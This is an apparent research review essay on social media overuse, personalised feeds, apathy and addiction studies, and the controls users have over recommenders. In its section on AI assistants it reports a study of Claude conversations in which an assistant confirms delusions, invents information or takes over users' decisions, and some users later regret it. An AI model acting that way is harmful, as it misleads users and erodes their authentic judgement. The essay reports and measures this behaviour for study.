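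Overuse does not mean people would be better off without social media. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, and cites estimates that the platforms are worth far more than that to people. The payments improved overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. Neither the payments nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

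The experiment also cannot show how much of the overuse comes from personalisation, because the researchers changed how long people used the apps but did not change the feeds. Web browsers accounted for 44 of the 153 minutes. The Douyin trial in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* comes closer to linking habit with personalised recommendations. People in that trial who had switched off personalisation for four weeks used the app less afterwards.

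In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently. In their brief discussing the case, Allcott and colleagues say they think a central difficulty for courts and regulators is distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones, since both increase use. They propose asking whether people would choose a feature if they decided in advance. By that standard, a better recommender would be engaging if it made someone want to set aside more time for videos, and addictive if it made her want a stricter limit.

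### Whether a limit reveals a real wish

People may accept limits for other reasons. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that committed them to going to the gym. Many accepted, but their choices partly reflected mistaken beliefs and inconsistent judgements of what the contracts were worth. In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues that people frequently choose the wrong contract and can end up worse off. According to Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, experiments suggest that a generous limit can increase the time people spend, while a very tight one reduces it.

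Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks, whereas the gym-goers made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who set tighter limits were also more likely to say that they wanted to cut down and to report symptoms of addiction. This makes it unlikely that they set limits only to please the researchers. Some limits may still have been unwise, and when participants extended them, as they often did, they may sometimes have been correcting a plan that was too strict.

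### One more episode

*Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) used payment records from an American app to compare how long people planned to watch with how long they watched. The app shows a drama in 80 one-minute episodes, which viewers unlock with non-refundable tokens. Larger token packages cost less per episode, so Bao inferred viewers' plans from the packages they chose. On average, paying viewers planned to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51, and they spent $5.51 more than necessary because they kept buying small packages.

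Bao's explanation is that temptation covers only the next few minutes, a window that moves forward as the viewer watches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each minute of the drama is worth 3 cents less to a woman than whatever else she could be doing, but temptation adds 5 cents to each of the next two minutes. The next two one-minute episodes each seem worth 2 cents more than the alternative, so she plans to watch both and then stop. Once she has watched the first, the third becomes tempting too, so she keeps putting off stopping. But she would turn down a single four-minute episode, because its apparent value is (4 × −3) + (2 × 5) = −2 cents.

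In this account, short clips cause overuse by dividing a long session into many small decisions. This explanation does not require personalisation, since the next episode of a drama is the same for everyone. A personalised feed might make each clip more tempting, but that cannot be tested with the app's records.

Buying a small package can also be sensible for someone who isn't sure she will like the drama. But Bao found that 69 per cent of people who bought the smallest package bought more at the next opportunity, and that this pattern did not depend on how many episodes they had already seen. Someone who has watched 40 episodes should have a fair idea of whether she likes the drama, though she may not know whether the next 20 will be any good.

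The estimate of how far ahead temptation extends depends heavily on the model. It was 4.7 minutes in the 2025 version and 11.2 minutes in a later abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). The estimate that people watch 82 per cent more than they intend was the same in both.

This error is much larger than the one Allcott and colleagues found. Their participants who received no payments or limits underestimated their future use by only about 4 per cent. Both results could be right, because someone can misjudge almost every session and still predict her monthly use from experience.

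### Ideal and actual preferences

People may also regret what they watch more than how long they watch it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommenders to test this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, and trained a separate model to predict each answer. New participants then reacted to 42 posts about articles, and the software used their reactions to recommend one of ten other articles. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive the article the models predicted they would most "actually" want to read, the one they would most "ideally" want to read, or one chosen at random.

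The main comparison covers the 2,504 of the 6,488 participants whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
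| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The two systems served different kinds of preference. The ideal system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual system was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Both did better than random recommendations on every measure, so personalisation itself was useful to people.

People both chose the actual-preference articles more often and enjoyed them more, so these results do not show wanting without liking. The conflict was between what people enjoyed and what they thought was good for them. This resembles the struggle between the impulsive and deliberate selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model more than the behaviour of Berridge's rats.

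The experiment also differs from ordinary use. Participants who turned down the recommended article had to read a random one instead, and everyone later read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, but a user who doesn't want to read the worthy articles in her feed can close it. Participants' willingness to use the service again is encouraging, but it is a prediction made after one article.

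### Engagement ranking on Twitter

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension in February 2023 to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Each user then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

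Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that Twitter selected were much angrier, and its ranking as a whole favoured tweets hostile to political opponents.

Twitter's ranking therefore did not generally show people things they didn't want to see, though it did worse on politics. The overall gain in how much people wanted to see the tweets was tiny, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking increased time on the platform. More time on a feed seems to be poor evidence that people value its contents.

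Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection. But nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

### Whether stated wishes are truer

These findings matter less if people give answers that flatter themselves. Someone may say she would ideally read about pensions because she likes to think of herself as someone who does. For the same reason, she may then say that reading about them made her better off. The main benefit Khambatta and colleagues found could therefore partly reflect the same bias as the preferences they used to produce it.

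People can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) notes that people often cannot explain their own preferences. It argues against replacing behaviour with stated preferences and recommends combining the two with other signals. Research by Anderson and Wood, described in a Nature Asia press release (2025), suggests that news coverage of social media "addiction" may lead Instagram users to overestimate how addicted they are.

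Still, the desire to look good cannot explain all of people's answers. Users in Milli and colleagues' study were happy to keep attacks on their opponents in their feeds. People trying to appear fair-minded would be unlikely to admit that. Their answers show that people can sincerely want unattractive things, and that a feed built on such wishes is not necessarily good for public debate.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person, to try to reduce the temptation to look good. Participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed would have, and found the result more satisfying. But the researchers had selected people whose own behaviour differed from their stated preferences, so the study cannot show how common that difference is.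 People may also choose healthier news for others than they would want for themselves.

How researchers ask people what they want from a feed also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48 per cent of the time and a baseline feed 29 per cent of the time. Feeds based on settings that people chose by hand did no better than the baseline.

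A wish for a different feed is most convincing when people will pay for it and still hold it afterwards. A researcher could charge users a small price to choose between a week of an ideal-preference feed and a week of their usual one, then ask them each evening which they would rather have had. If a user pays for the ideal feed, longs for the usual one while scrolling, and is glad of her choice the next morning, temptation is a good explanation for her usual behaviour. If she regrets the choice all week and returns to her old feed without complaint, her original wish probably reflected how she liked to see herself more than what she wanted. Allcott and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this test, since participants were willing to pay for limits on their use and mostly kept them.

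### Compulsion and apathy in the same person

Compulsive use is in some ways the opposite of apathy. *When time slows down* describes people addicted to social networks as strongly motivated to stay online, distressed when they cannot connect, and likely to organise their activities around the internet. An apathetic person might spend hours on a feed because nothing else interests her, but not mind much if somebody took it away.

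A person who sets a limit and keeps it for 12 weeks still has a goal and is acting on it. This is only weak evidence against severe apathy, because setting a limit takes very little effort. Allcott and colleagues did not measure how hard people would work for anything unrelated to their phones.

One person could still show both apathy and compulsion. A man who has lost interest in football and his friends might fill his evenings with clips, then find that each notification pulls him back. Or he might start with a compulsion, stay up late because of it, and become too tired to care about much else. Severe apathy would probably weaken the pull of the feed too, so the combination seems more likely when the apathy is mild.

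Treadway and colleagues' button-pressing task could help tell these cases apart if people did it both with and without their phones nearby. The invented figures below show how often a man might choose the hard option.

| | Phone in another room | Phone beside him, with notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Before he used the feed | 40% | 38% |
| Compulsion only | 40% | 25% |
| Apathy only | 27% | 25% |
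| Both | 27% | 12% |

If researchers tested a person only with their phone beside them, compulsion and apathy would look the same. Researchers could also confuse the two if they used a questionnaire that measured how much the person gets done but not whether they still want to do it.

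## Surveys and usage records on apathy, motivation and dependence

If personalised feeds make people apathetic, heavy users should be more apathetic than light users. A simple survey could check this, but hardly anyone has run one.

The Apathy Motivation Index would be a suitable questionnaire. *Distinct Subtypes of Apathy Revealed by the Apathy Motivation Index* (Ang, Lockwood and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for healthy people, using answers from almost a thousand. It scores behavioural, social and emotional apathy separately, so it could distinguish a student who no longer starts anything from one who starts many things but has lost interest in her friends. No study seems to have compared these scores with people's use of feeds.

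*Exploratory structural equation modeling analysis of the Apathy Assessment Scale* analyses a different apathy scale, completed by university students who use TikTok. It recommends seminars to reduce the apathy that superficial content can cause. But the study aimed to find out which questions belong together, and it had no non-users for comparison. *Smartphone Dependency and Parental Attitudes Effects on Students' Academic Apathy* uses a large panel of Korean adolescents, but academic apathy is a narrow measure, since a teenager who doesn't care about school may still care a great deal about other things, such as football.

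### Enjoyment and effort

The most informative survey, *Not Feeling It* (Thomas, Mittmann and colleagues, 2026), measured anhedonia, or reduced pleasure, in 300 people aged 18 to 30. Participants named things they enjoyed in four areas (social activities, hobbies, sensory experiences, and food and drink) and rated how much they would enjoy them now, so someone who has never liked parties isn't counted as anhedonic for that reason. They also reported how often in the past year they had struggled to control their social media use, put it before other things, or had problems because of it.

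For each measure, the table shows the difference in anhedonia, in standard deviations, between people who were one standard deviation apart on that measure but alike on the others.

| Measure | Difference in anhedonia |
|---|---|
| Number of drugs used in the past month | 0.20 |
| Problems with social media | −0.03 |
| Mindfulness | −0.14 |
| Frequency of leisure activities | −0.19 |
| Coping by planning and solving problems | −0.29 |

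Problems with social media were essentially unrelated to anhedonia. The margin of error is about 0.1 either way, so a weak link is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

But comparing only people who go out equally often would hide part of the effect if feeds make people listless by keeping them at home. The scale also mainly measures enjoyment, so it could miss people who expect to enjoy a concert but don't bother to buy a ticket.

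Two teams have measured effort directly, but with access to social media as the reward. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2023) gave 51 students a version of Treadway and colleagues' button-pressing task with this reward, at the start and end of a week in which they tried to stay off social networking sites. The students worked no harder at the end, which suggests that abstaining had not increased their wanting. They felt less bored during the week but also had fewer positive feelings.

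Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, gave people repeated choices about whether to work for time on TikTok. They used these choices to estimate wanting, which they defined as a person's general willingness to accept the work, regardless of the size of the reward or the effort. In the first experiment, 95 people wanted TikTok about as much as Netflix, although they liked it less. In the second, 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok liked it more than 113 who said they did not, but there was no clear difference in wanting between the groups.

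These results count against compulsion, which should increase wanting without increasing liking. They are also weak evidence against general apathy, since people who had become less willing to make an effort for anything would probably have turned down more of the work. But the comparison between the two groups was inconclusive, because the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed.

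The measure of wanting is also open to doubt. All participants in the second experiment also worked for a version of TikTok without colour or sound. They liked it almost a full standard deviation less, but their wanting score did not change. Perhaps they accepted the work because they had agreed to take part in an experiment, or because pressing buttons was better than waiting. If the score did not reflect the loss of colour and sound, it could also have missed a real difference between the groups.

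Neither team offered a reward unrelated to screens, so neither tested whether people would work for other goals. *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making* describes a more suitable tool, a smartphone game in which people choose between easier and harder options for rewards. People with higher apathy scores chose less effortful options over the following two weeks. A researcher could add the game to a study that records how long participants spend on each app.

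### The wider evidence on short videos

There is far more research on related outcomes. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of short-form video use, cognition and mental health, covering 71 studies and 98,299 people (Mathur, Business Standard). People who engaged more with short videos tended to have poorer attention and more anxiety, stress and depression (Dolan, 2025, *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health*). Engagement was not significantly correlated with body image or self-esteem (esanum, *TikTok and Co*).

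Anxiety, poor attention and depression are all different from apathy. An anxious student may desperately want to pass her exams, and a student with poor attention may want to finish a novel as much as ever but keep losing her place. Depression is closer to apathy because it often includes a loss of interest, but a person can also score highly on a depression scale because she feels sad and sleeps badly.

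*Effects of Short Video Addiction on the Motivation and Well-Being*, a 2022 survey of Chinese vocational students, found that students with more signs of short-video addiction were less motivated to learn, both for its own sake and for outside rewards. The paper describes this as an effect of the addiction, but the survey cannot rule out that unmotivated students watch more videos.

Many of the studies in the meta-analysis have the same problem, because they measured everything at one time. Combining 71 studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove any bias they share.

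### How listlessness could come first

A feed asks very little of anyone, so people who are already listless may choose it over activities that take more effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are listless. Of these, 60 per cent become heavy users of feeds, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. The feeds change nobody's motivation. A survey would find this:

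| | Listless | Not listless | Share who are listless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Light users | 80 | 560 | 12.5% |

Heavy users are almost three times as likely to be listless, and a newspaper might report that feeds sap motivation.

The same table could come from a second town, where 360 people become heavy users for reasons unrelated to motivation, such as a long bus ride to work. At the usual rate of 12.5 per cent, 45 of them would have been listless anyway, and the feeds make another 75 listless. Banning feeds would help those 75 people but nobody in the first town. In a third town, bad sleep might cause both the listlessness and the scrolling.

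A survey that questioned everyone in January and again in June could help tell the first two towns apart. In the first town, people who were listless in January would be more likely to take up heavy scrolling by June. In the second, people who were scrolling heavily but not listless in January would be more likely to become listless by June.

### Following the same people

Researchers usually analyse such data with two equations, which together make up a cross-lagged model. With apathy as the outcome, they would be:

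Later apathy = a × earlier apathy + b × earlier feed use

Later feed use = c × earlier feed use + d × earlier apathy

A positive b means that heavier users became more apathetic than lighter users who had started out equally apathetic. Reverse causation predicts a positive d, but b and d can both be positive.

Most existing studies measure depression or a related trait instead of apathy. *A systematic review of gender differences* describes a study in which Wang, Ma and Meng followed 4,274 people for six months. Problematic smartphone use predicted later depression (b = 0.09), and depression predicted later problematic use almost as strongly (d = 0.08). These figures are in standard deviations, so both effects are small.

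*The association between problematic short video use and suicidal ideation* describes a study of 1,163 Chinese students that came closer to measuring apathy by treating each symptom of depression separately. Two of the symptoms that predicted later problems were anhedonia (loss of pleasure) and "tolerance" (needing more and more short video). Anhedonia may therefore be one reason people watch short videos, as well as a possible result of watching them.

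Short-video addiction can also correlate with a trait at one time without predicting it later. *Relationships Between Psychological Resilience, Rejection Sensitivity, and Short-Video Addiction in University Students* (2026) reports that less resilient students had more symptoms of short-video addiction, with a correlation of −0.35. But those symptoms did not significantly predict resilience six months later (−0.04). Low resilience did predict slightly more addiction later (−0.07), which is consistent with low resilience contributing to addiction rather than the reverse.

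The best evidence against reverse causation comes from *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, which uses four annual rounds of a large American study that began when the children were nine or ten. According to FOX 29's *Social media use triples depression symptoms for pre-teens*, children who increased their social media use later had more depressive symptoms, but symptoms did not predict later use. The study started between 2016 and 2018 and covered social media in general, including time spent with friends, so it provides little evidence about personalised video feeds in particular. FOX 29 also reports that the depression scores came from parents, who may not notice when a child loses interest in things.

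Even in a long study, researchers can mistake a lasting difference between people for a change within them. Someone with chronic insomnia may be both more tired and more attached to her phone every time researchers ask. Comparing each person with her own usual level avoids this problem. *Caught in the daily scroll* (2026) made this comparison for 389 young adults in China, who answered questions during daily life, and found no significant effect in either direction between short videos and anxiety. However, apathy may build up too slowly for a study of daily changes to detect.

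*Problematic TikTok use severity, self-control, and school engagement* (Liu, 2025) reports on a survey of 590 university students in South China, conducted three times over a year. Those with more problematic TikTok use at the start had less self-control six months later, and those with less self-control were less engaged in their studies six months after that. The link through self-control was substantial only among men, and it was stronger in students who mostly watched videos than in those who used TikTok actively.

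This is roughly the sequence one would expect if feeds reduced people's ability to pursue goals. The analysis adjusted for students' initial engagement, but the summary does not list an adjustment for their initial self-control. Low initial self-control could explain both their TikTok problems and their later disengagement.

In the other study, of high-school students, addictive use of short videos predicted a decline in the ability to cope with schoolwork. Petrova (2026), in *Study links short-form video addiction to a decline in teenagers' academic coping skills*, reports that these students also focused less on the future. This could weaken goal-directed wanting, because someone who rarely thinks about next year has little reason to work for it. But students might also think less about the future because school is going badly, and watch videos to avoid thinking about it.

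### What people say and what they watch

Most of these studies rely on people's own accounts of their habits. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) checked such accounts against records from TikTok. They first asked 1,590 users six questions about symptoms of addiction, such as relapse and withdrawal. They classed users as "highly likely addicted" if they reported at least four symptoms or agreed that they were addicted. About 27 per cent met this standard. Only 55 per cent of those who reported at least four symptoms called themselves addicted.

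The researchers then obtained viewing histories from 107 of these users, covering 4.2 million views.

| | Less likely addicted | Moderately likely | Highly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average viewing per day | 50 minutes | 62 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Average length of a session | 8.1 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average gap between sessions | 9 hours | 4–5 hours | 4–5 hours |
| Videos watched to the end | 29% | 31% | 29% |

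The group with the most symptoms watched more because they opened the app more often. They stayed about as long each time as anyone else and were no more likely to finish a video. Yang and colleagues see the frequent returns as a sign of compulsion, and notifications or boredom could trigger a compulsion to open the app. But the middle group returned just as often, and someone whose job has many short breaks might do the same without compulsion.

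Yang and colleagues also trained software to identify the highly likely addicted users from their viewing records. Of the 107 users, 39 were in this group. The software flagged 27 people, 18 of them correctly, so it missed 21 of the 39. Overall, it classified 72 per cent of users correctly, compared with the 64 per cent it would have classified correctly by flagging nobody.

Hours of viewing are a poor substitute for asking people whether their use causes them trouble, because addiction depends on harm and a log doesn't record whether someone missed a deadline or quarrelled with her husband. The viewing histories also came from a selected group, since the researchers required at least 90 days of viewing and most survey participants donated no data.

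Asking people how long they watch is no more reliable. Earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues found that TikTok users tend to overestimate their time, while Facebook users overestimate their time but underestimate their number of visits. Random errors make a real link between feeds and apathy harder to detect. Errors can also create a false link if apathetic people overestimate more than others do. Suppose two women each watch for 90 minutes, but the one who feels listless reports three hours because she thinks she wasted the evening. A survey would record her as the heavier user.

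### Leaving decisions to an AI assistant

AI assistants can take over more from a user than a feed can. An assistant might tell a user to leave her boyfriend and write the message for her. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm from this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

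The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the trees. It could also draft a public comment that does not express her view.

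A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Type | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
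| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 0.01–0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day that would be 76,000 cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. The recorded signs of actual harm probably understate how often it occurs, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

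Claude models did the classifying. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the models' ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A model that rated every mild case as moderate would pass this test and still greatly inflate the rates.

People can delegate a decision and still want the outcome. A patient who is desperate to get well may still let her doctor choose the treatment. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked an assistant what to say to someone they were attracted to, often over more than fifty exchanges, and seem to have sent its words almost unchanged. They delegated the wording and much of the strategy, but they clearly wanted something and put some effort into getting it.

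Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They do not count deference as disempowerment in itself, and they count losing a skill as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she can still go where she wants.

Their definition is also about what happens to a person in a particular situation, whereas the apathy hypothesis is about a lasting loss of motivation. A single conversation cannot show whether a user would have made the decision alone a year earlier. Transcripts would also tend to miss people who had stopped wanting anything enough to ask, because a user has to start the conversation.

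In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this might reflect a conflict between people's short-term preferences and their long-term interests, or a lasting human desire to defer. A user can also approve of a message before finding out how the recipient responds. Some people who had sent the assistant's drafts still had wishes of their own but had not acted on them. They later wrote that "it wasn't me" and that they should have trusted their own intuition.

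## Whether users feel in control, and whether the controls work

People have some control over their feeds. They can search, subscribe to channels, turn off autoplay or mark a video "Not Interested". Using these controls takes a little effort and some idea of what one wants, so it matters whether people use them and whether they work. Whether people feel in control doesn't show whether the controls work, because people can feel in control when their instructions have no effect on the feed, or powerless when everything they do changes it.

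### What makes people feel in control

*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) asked 120 American users of YouTube's phone app to name three things about the app that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time, and three that made them feel least in control. Their answers describe the app as it was several years ago. The table shows the nine features they mentioned most often.

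| Feature | Times mentioned | Share of mentions that said it reduced control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Adverts | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Viewing history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Play and pause controls | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

Users complained about YouTube's recommendations more than anything else. The published percentages imply that 42 complaints were about irrelevant or repetitive recommendations, 33 were about the settings for changing them, and 24 were about relevant recommendations, which users often found too tempting. In another 21 answers, users said that relevant recommendations made them feel more in control. If anticipating what users want took away their sense of agency, relevant recommendations should have bothered them more than irrelevant ones.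 But users may not notice the influence of a recommendation they like.

Playlists helped participants feel in control by letting them decide what to watch before they started. Some described the end of a playlist as a good place to stop, whereas recommendations were "endless". Participants may also have judged the app somewhat too harshly. They cited their own willpower 28 times as a reason they felt in control, but only once as a reason they felt less in control.

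In the second part of the study, 13 users in Seattle sketched changes to the app and compared mock-ups. One home page had unlimited recommendations, another showed three and a button for more, and a third showed none. Participants wanted more control when they came for something specific, such as a recipe, but preferred to let YouTube choose when they wanted to relax. One said having to search would put them in control but take more time. Letting a feed choose can therefore be a sensible way to save effort, and the same person may want different settings at different times.

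Later researchers have designed more elaborate controls. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for how much weight to give each of five kinds of data, including searches, viewing behaviour and friends' activity. Users could also choose whether recent or older behaviour counted more. An icon on each video showed which data had most influenced its selection, and a diary recorded how the user's actions had changed the feed.

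Participants said these features helped them understand the recommendations and see how to influence them. But the mock-up only simulated a working app, so they could not find out whether moving a slider would improve their feed or whether they would still be adjusting it a month later.

### Users who train their feeds

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment that tested whether users think about what the software might learn from their reactions, which they would not do if feeds made them entirely passive. The 750 participants used a music player built for the study. The researchers told half of them that their behaviour would shape their own later recommendations, and the other half that it would only contribute to general data about people's tastes. They also told some participants that the software learned from likes and dislikes, others that it learned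 from listening time, and the rest nothing about how it worked. Everyone saw the same songs and, apart from a few words, the same screens.

Both kinds of information changed what people did. *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* reports that participants used the like and dislike buttons more when they expected personal recommendations. They also changed behaviour that the instructions had not mentioned, which makes it less likely that they were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they definitely adjusted their behaviour in this way on the platforms they normally used.

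Cen gives the example of a Spotify user who skips songs she likes so that Spotify won't play her too many similar ones. She gives up a small pleasure now for a better selection later, which takes foresight and a little patience. Her behaviour is another reason, besides those Brown lists, why viewing is poor evidence of what people want, since a recommender that counts skips as dislikes will be wrong about these songs.

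These results are good evidence that users are not purely passive, but they show little about effortful wanting. Pressing a button takes a fraction of a second, and the researchers had just told people that it mattered. Someone who had lost interest in their job and friends could still train their feed carefully.

Users also push back against recommendations they don't want, which researchers call algorithmic resistance. In *Platform-use motivations and bridging social capital in recommendation-driven social media*, Shi, Ma and Wang (2026) surveyed 459 users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu about one form of it, in which people stay on a platform but try to change what it shows them, for example by clicking "Not interested" or changing their searches. People who used Xiaohongshu mainly to find information or talk to others resisted less, and people who used it for entertainment resisted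 more.

This seems to conflict with Lukoff and colleagues' finding that participants wanted less control when relaxing. Shi and colleagues suggest that people looking for entertainment are especially bothered when a feed becomes repetitive or hard to leave. Both findings could be right if people are happy to let a feed choose until it stops being fun, and then try to correct it.

People who resisted more also reported less contact with new people and ideas. Filtering recommendations may have made them miss some chance discoveries. But the survey measured everything at one time, so they may instead have started resisting because the platform was already showing them little of value.

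### What happens after "Not Interested"

Many TikTok users complain that the "Not Interested" button does not work. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested it with automated accounts on simulated Android phones. They used three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting) and repeated the following procedure five times for each:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its For You feed, watching the ones on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds.
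2. The researchers copied the account's For You viewing history to several new accounts. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
3. For a further 200 videos, half the copies carried on as before, and half went back to watching videos on the topic without marking them.

Copying gave the researchers accounts with identical histories, so later differences between the feeds were probably due to what each account did next.

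TikTok's recommendations adapted quickly. By the end of the first stage, the chosen topic had made up 38 to 45 per cent of the videos, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 per cent for accounts that had skipped every video from the start.

In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The table gives the results of the 15 main runs. A topic "returned" if an account that had gone back to watching it saw significantly more of it than an account that had not.

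| Topic | "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore works, though not reliably better than skipping. The comparison may underestimate the button's effect, because the accounts watched each video before marking it, and watching is a sign of interest. Pressing the button as soon as a video appears might work better.

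According to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, an audit found that unwanted topics could reappear within minutes once an account stopped pressing the "Not Interested" button. But these accounts had also started watching the videos again, so the audit did not test what happens when someone stops pressing the button and skips the videos, as most people probably would.

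Whether a topic should return depends on why the person is watching it again. Someone who has regained an interest in cooking will probably be glad to see more of it, but someone who is trying to give up gambling and watches one betting video in a weak moment would want TikTok to keep following her earlier instruction. TikTok can't tell these cases apart from the button press, because people use the same button whether they find a topic boring or too tempting. One YouTube user in Lukoff and colleagues' survey used a similar button to hide videos because they were tempting. A recommender that took written instructions, like the one Lazar and colleagues propose, could let the person giving up gambling ask for no betting videos even if she watched one.

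The button is also hard to find. Users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video, and Kaplan and colleagues think many may not know it exists. They also caution that real people follow more topics than these accounts did, and mark unwanted videos less consistently. A small reduction in videos on a topic might not satisfy someone who expected them to disappear.

### Recommenders with adjustable settings

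An adjustable recommender lets people choose what kind of recommendations they get instead of rejecting items one at a time. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) gave 22 people a film recommender for 53 days. Participants could switch between ordinary personalised recommendations and a list in which 60 per cent of the titles came from a wider range of genres. They could also ask why the software had suggested a film or tell it not to suggest that film again.

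Participants changed their settings 248 times in total, or about once every five days per person, and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5. Nobody used the recommender without the controls, so it is unclear whether the controls made participants more satisfied.

Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation, because participants clicked on 65.4 per cent of the personalised recommendations and 62.1 per cent of the more varied ones. This is weak evidence. If each mode supplied half of the study's 1,867 recommendations, the margin of error on the 3.3-point difference would be about 4.4 percentage points. It would probably be larger still because all the clicks came from only 22 people.

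The participants also chose when to use each mode, so they may have switched to the varied list when they were already bored. Such high click rates suggest they were behaving more like testers than ordinary viewers, who ignore nearly everything a feed shows them.

Even a good control helps only the people who use it. Gao and colleagues planned a trial to compare two messages for Douyin users, one warning about overuse and one claiming that switching off personalisation could broaden the information they saw. Two groups would receive both messages a week apart, in opposite orders, and a third would read unrelated text of similar length.

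The researchers have not posted results in the trial's registry entry. The results may overstate how many people would switch off personalisation after seeing such a message in everyday life, because all the participants will have found the setting. The plan requires everyone, including the third group, to send in a screenshot of the page where it appears. With 400 people in each group, the trial should reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points in how many switch off personalisation, or a smaller difference if few people do.

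### The right to a feed without profiling

In the European Union, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act gives users of the largest platforms the right to a feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as their online behaviour. Platforms that offer more than one kind of feed must also make the choice "directly and easily accessible" where people see the content, as the digital rights group EDRi (2026) explains in a complaint about YouTube.

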